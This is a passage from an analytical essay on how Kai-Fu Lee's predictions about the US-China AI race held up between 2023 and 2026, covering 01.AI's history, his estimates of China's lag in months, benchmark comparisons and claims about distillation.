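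Later evidence is more favourable to China. The robot count fits poorly with Ding's account of slow automation, and in the McKinsey survey, Chinese organisations are level with North American ones. Baidu says one of its industrial AI products now has customers in 25 of China's 41 main branches of industry, although one customer is enough for a branch to count. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China can both pursue the most advanced models and deploy AI widely.

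Ding's emphasis has shifted. In 2023 he advised Washington to keep calm about China and called the status quo a defensible choice. By September 2025, in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he was arguing that the United States was preparing for the wrong race and needed a national strategy for diffusion. In an early 2026 interview, reposted in part in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), he says the Trump administration has done far more to harm American diffusion than to help it. He doesn't withdraw his finding about China, but his criticism makes America's lead look less secure than he suggested in 2023. He also expects the contest to last decades. Electricity took some forty years after the first dynamo to raise American productivity, and if AI follows a similar timescale, Lee's five-year forecasts could have covered only the beginning.

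### Entrepreneurs and officials

Lee's claim about tough entrepreneurs has held up well. Toutiao began as a copy of the American site BuzzFeed and, by Brown's account, grew to be worth ten times as much. Rui Ma, the founder of TechBuzz China, said in *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma* (Leong, 2026) that Chinese AI is cheap because competition at home is brutal, and that the low prices are not part of an export plan.

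The same competition weakens Lee's further claim that China led in profits. CSIS reports that total profits in electric cars, where companies also compete for government support, fell by 33 per cent between 2017 and 2024. Lee had used company valuations as evidence, and by that standard China now does badly. In January 2026 Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, less than Tesla alone. That total excludes ByteDance, which is private, but adding it would still leave the Chinese firms far below the largest American companies.

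Government has mattered most where it is the customer, as in the police contracts that Beraja and colleagues studied. Cities such as Liuzhou also invest in robotics companies and find them local work. Local governments provide 80 per cent of government support, according to CSIS. Ma describes Chinese cities as providing services to start-ups and leaving the market to decide which ones succeed.

Beijing has also been pushing adoption harder. In October 2025 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US government commission, describes a strategy of open models and rapid deployment, but does not settle whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because American export controls limit its access to chips. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, thinks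 the plan could bring great growth but also speed up social unrest. Lee tends to play down that risk when he describes officials who deploy first and correct later.

A permissive government has not been the deciding factor in driverless taxis. Chinese cities let Apollo Go carry passengers without a driver in 2022, but the largest service grew under Californian regulators, who publish records of its rides and collisions. In August 2026, those regulators approved its expansion across 18 counties.

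## How Lee's view changed, 2023 to 2026

Lee founded 01.AI in Beijing in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, to build large language models. Until then he had mostly funded and described Chinese AI companies rather than run them. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of start-ups were building models too. Lee told the journalists Osawa and Yang that this was only the "qualifying round".

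### 01.AI

He ran the company on the principles of his book. In a talk in March 2024 he complained that too many AI start-ups belonged to researchers who cared only about making a great model, as Hetzner reported in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (2024). He held up Huawei as the example to follow. The Chinese telecoms company took an obscure discovery by the Turkish researcher Erdal Arıkan, put nearly all its effort into making products from it, and overtook Ericsson in 5G networks.

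01.AI's first well-known model, Yi-34B, came out in November 2023 with open weights, so anyone could download and adapt it. Developers soon noticed that it had the same design as Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, except that 01.AI had renamed two components. 01.AI replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and it restored the original names. A design only specifies how a model's parameters connect, and the model's abilities come from training, so 01.AI had not copied Llama itself. The renaming did make its reliance on Meta's design harder to see. Still, 01.AI had done what Lee expected of Chinese engineers, which was to take a published American method and work hard on it.

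Lee also hoped that thrift could make up for a lack of money. He said 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning, its October 2024 model, in a month on 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about $3 million. The sum is plausible, since 2,000 chips running for 30 days make 1.44 million chip-hours, which cost $2.9 million at $2 an hour. But it covers only one successful run, not salaries, data or earlier experiments, so it isn't comparable with an American lab's whole budget.

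Despite its thrift, 01.AI announced on 2 January 2025 that most of its pre-training and infrastructure staff would move to Alibaba, according to *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), 虎嗅网's report on an internal speech by Lee. The company gave up pre-training models with a trillion parameters and turned to smaller, faster ones. At the worst point, a third of its desks were empty.

Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that Lee has since attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment". The dates don't quite fit, because DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, on 20 January, eighteen days after the announcement. DeepSeek may still have played a part, since its earlier models had already pushed prices down. Lee gave 宋 (2026) a more convincing explanation in *对话李开复*. He called building general models a war of resources that few companies would survive,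 and said he had asked how much money it would take to come first and how likely that was.

In March 2025 Lee predicted that only three big model developers would remain in China: DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. So far that looks wrong. Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups from 01.AI's generation, went public in early 2026, and a third, Moonshot, was worth about 330 billion yuan by July, according to 虎嗅网's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026). 01.AI's retreat therefore shows that a good team with too little capital could not keep competing, but it does not show that every Chinese start-up had to drop out.

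01.AI now adapts other companies' models for businesses. In March 2025, Lee compared DeepSeek to the kernel of Windows, the core that users never see, and said 01.AI would supply the rest of the operating system, according to the company's own account, 零一万物's *彭博社对话李开复*. For example, its software connects a model to a customer's documents and helps staff build applications on it. 01.AI closed its public model service in September 2026 and works with DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, as TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reports.

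Sales are growing, though more slowly than Lee forecast. He told Reuters in March 2025 that he expected several times the previous year's revenue of $15 million. Audited revenue for 2025 was 250 million yuan (about $35 million), a little over twice the previous year's. Orders passed 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, but only half the value of the 2025 orders became revenue that year. Lee plans to list the company in Hong Kong in 2027 and now describes it as a Chinese version of Palantir, the American company that builds data systems for governments and large businesses (Stanciuc, *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, 2026).

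The July article from 虎嗅网 argues that this business may not last, because customers sign out of personal trust in Lee and each project needs so much custom work that little carries over to the next. China's face recognition companies, which Lee had praised in 2018, had the same problem. The criticism also counts against Lee's 2024 claim to the Economic Club of New York that generative AI had removed the need to build every application separately, since 01.AI earns its money from the custom work that is still needed.

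### Six estimates of the gap

From 2023 to 2026, interviewers asked Lee how far behind China was, and he usually answered in months. Four of the answers below come from interviews in 2026. ITBear's *李开复彭博社专访* (2026) summarises his interview on Bloomberg's *The Mishal Husain Show*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one with Fortune, and 凤凰网's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026) covers one with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. The fourth, Capgemini's *Open vs. closed AI models*, is in Lee's own words.

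| Date | What Lee compared | His estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 01.AI with American companies such as OpenAI | Under 12 months behind | Hetzner |
| March 2025 | China with the United States | 3 months behind in some core technologies, ahead in some specific areas; previously 6–9 months behind in everything | The Kathmandu Post |
| 2026, month not given | Chinese models with their American counterparts | 6–9 months behind | Capgemini |
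| September 2026 | Leading Chinese models with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and others | About 6 months behind, and narrowing | ITBear |
| November 2026 | Chinese open-weight models with those of the biggest American companies | 6–12 months behind | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| December 2026 | Chinese with American AI performance | 6–12 months behind | 凤凰网 |

The estimates in the table cover different things, so they can't show that China nearly caught up in early 2025 and then fell back. The first is about one company, the second covers only some technologies, and the November one covers only open-weight models. Lee didn't name a test for any of them. In 2024 he said 01.AI had cut its gap from eight years to under twelve months in a single year, but the eight years look more like OpenAI's head start as a company than a measured difference between models.

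### How to measure months

To measure a gap in months, an analyst takes a Chinese model's score on a test, finds the first American model that scored as high, and counts the time between their releases. The gap for R1 depends heavily on the details of the comparison. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. OpenAI and DeepSeek published the scores below, which are for a school mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

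| Model | Date | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| o3 (announced only) | 20 December 2024 | 96.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

R1 matched the full o1 in mathematics, so the gap there was the six and a half weeks between their releases. In science it scored below even o1-preview, which had come out a little over four months before R1, so DeepSeek had not quite caught up. The shortfall was fewer than four questions and could easily be chance, but under a strict rule for what counts as catching up, those few questions would decide the result.

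Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. A month before R1 came out, OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher on both tests, but the public could not use it until April 2025. If announced models count, R1 was further behind, though nobody could yet say by how many months. The 2026 estimates have the same problem. In the Capgemini interview, Lee mentions that Anthropic had given only selected American firms access to its powerful Mythos model.

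*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security intelligence company Recorded Future, used people's preferences instead of exams. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into Elo scores, like those used in chess. The company compared the top Chinese and American scores each month from January 2024 and found a gap that varied between three and six months. It says R1 cut the gap to under three months by matching o1. That figure is correct only if counted from o1's December release, but the report dates o1 to September 2024, which would make the gap four months.

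01.AI did well by this measure. In May 2024 its Yi-Large model matched the score that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had reached less than three months earlier. Lee had been more modest that March, when he estimated that his company was less than twelve months behind. In May he told Fortune that it would be "steps behind" when OpenAI's next big model arrived.

Two later estimates differ on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Both could be right, because Epoch tested one skill, while Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

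Lee's most recent estimate of the lag is six to twelve months. The lower end is close to Epoch's figure, and the whole range is at least twice Raschka's. This is a longer lag than one would expect him to give when his company sells Chinese models, though he sells them as nearly as good and much cheaper, and customers who accept that with a three-month lag will probably accept it with a six-month one.

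### Does distillation flatter the followers?

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than reaching the same level independently. If Chinese companies rely on it, the gap in months measures how fast they can copy, and is weak evidence of how they would do without a stronger model to copy.

The American government takes this view. The Next Web reported that in September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that November that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

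What outsiders know about DeepSeek's engineering supports the second view. Recorded Future describes how DeepSeek reduced the memory its models need, designed them to use only some of their parameters for each word, and wrote instructions for Nvidia's chips at a lower level than most programmers use. A company can't learn these techniques from another model's answers. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it.

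Distillation probably shortens the gap. That matters little to a business choosing a model, which cares what the model can do and what it costs, however it was trained. The objection is serious for the question of which country could lead, because a company that depends on a stronger model's outputs will find it hard to overtake that model. If American companies block the practice and the gap then widens, the official was right.

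### What he kept, dropped and added

Lee still thinks the United States is better at discovery. In November 2026 he told Fortune that doubting China's ability to make breakthroughs was "valid" and that America was "way ahead". He also still plays down the role of the state. He told the magazine that competition, not a government plan, had led Chinese companies to release open models, and that venture capital funds them just as it funds American ones. Two weeks earlier, his company 01.AI had announced an investment of hundreds of millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, where it will move its headquarters.

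Lee's view of who leads in AI applications has become more specific. At a conference in October 2025, he said he expected ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to move faster in consumer AI than American companies such as Meta, and that China was ahead in affordable robots, VentureBeat reports. He thought the United States led in research and business AI. Chinese companies, he said, aren't used to paying for software subscriptions. 01.AI's own sales support this, since about half its revenue comes from abroad. He also said that American investors put their money into generative AI, while Chinese investors put theirs into robotics. These views are close to his 2018 forecasts, except that he is now much more confident about robots.

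Lee has largely dropped the claim that China leads in profits. In 2026 he began to compare American labs to Apple's iPhone and Chinese labs to Android phones. Apple makes more money, but far more people own an Android phone. He told Bloomberg that the choice was between a new Tesla for $50,000 and a used one for $15,000 that performs like a model from six months ago. 凤凰网's *李开复重磅发声* (2026) reports that he said in the same interview that Chinese AI would be the Android for people in developing countries who can't afford an iPhone.

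Lee still says that Chinese companies exist to make money, which doesn't rule out American companies making more. But he has changed his mind about American companies' losses. In 2024 he warned of a reckoning for AI companies without profits. By late 2025 he defended OpenAI's enormous spending as an investment in future revenue, in a Bloomberg interview that the blogger mvark transcribed in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race* (2025).

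Lee's main addition is the role of open-weight models, which the book's argument did not depend on. In March 2025 he called the closed approach "unsustainable" and open source the only way forward, according to Liang and Li's *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*. Seven months later he told the October conference that he didn't think open models would win, and that more of the money would stay with closed ones. The iPhone comparison grew out of this later position.

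Lee told Capgemini that Chinese companies publish their work because they can't win with closed models. He said they learn from each other like a study group, while American labs behave like researchers who each hope for a Nobel Prize. He estimated that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth as much on training as the top American companies and get models 90 to 95 per cent as capable. He didn't say how he measured capability, and a model that fails on the hardest tenth of a company's work may be worth much less to that company than 90 per cent of the price of a top American model.

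The comparison with phones has two weaknesses. First, profits might put the leading AI companies beyond their rivals' reach, which never happened with Apple. Lee himself told Capgemini that if American companies come to dominate, it will be because revenue pays for more computing power, which produces better models, which bring in more revenue. Second, open-weight models may not bring their developers data. Google earns money from Android users through search and its app store, and learns from what they do, but a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines need not pay the developer or send any data back. So the models could spread around the world without giving their Chinese makers the "closed loop" data that Lee considers their advantage.

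Language models have weakened China's advantage in data, but Lee told Capgemini that he expects it to return as devices record more speech, video and physical activity, partly because people in China object less to being recorded. 01.AI already records every meeting with a ByteDance device, and a language model analyses the recordings for him. But earlier in the same interview, he said that companies throughout the world are deeply worried about their confidential data improving somebody else's model. That worry would apply to recordings of their meetings.
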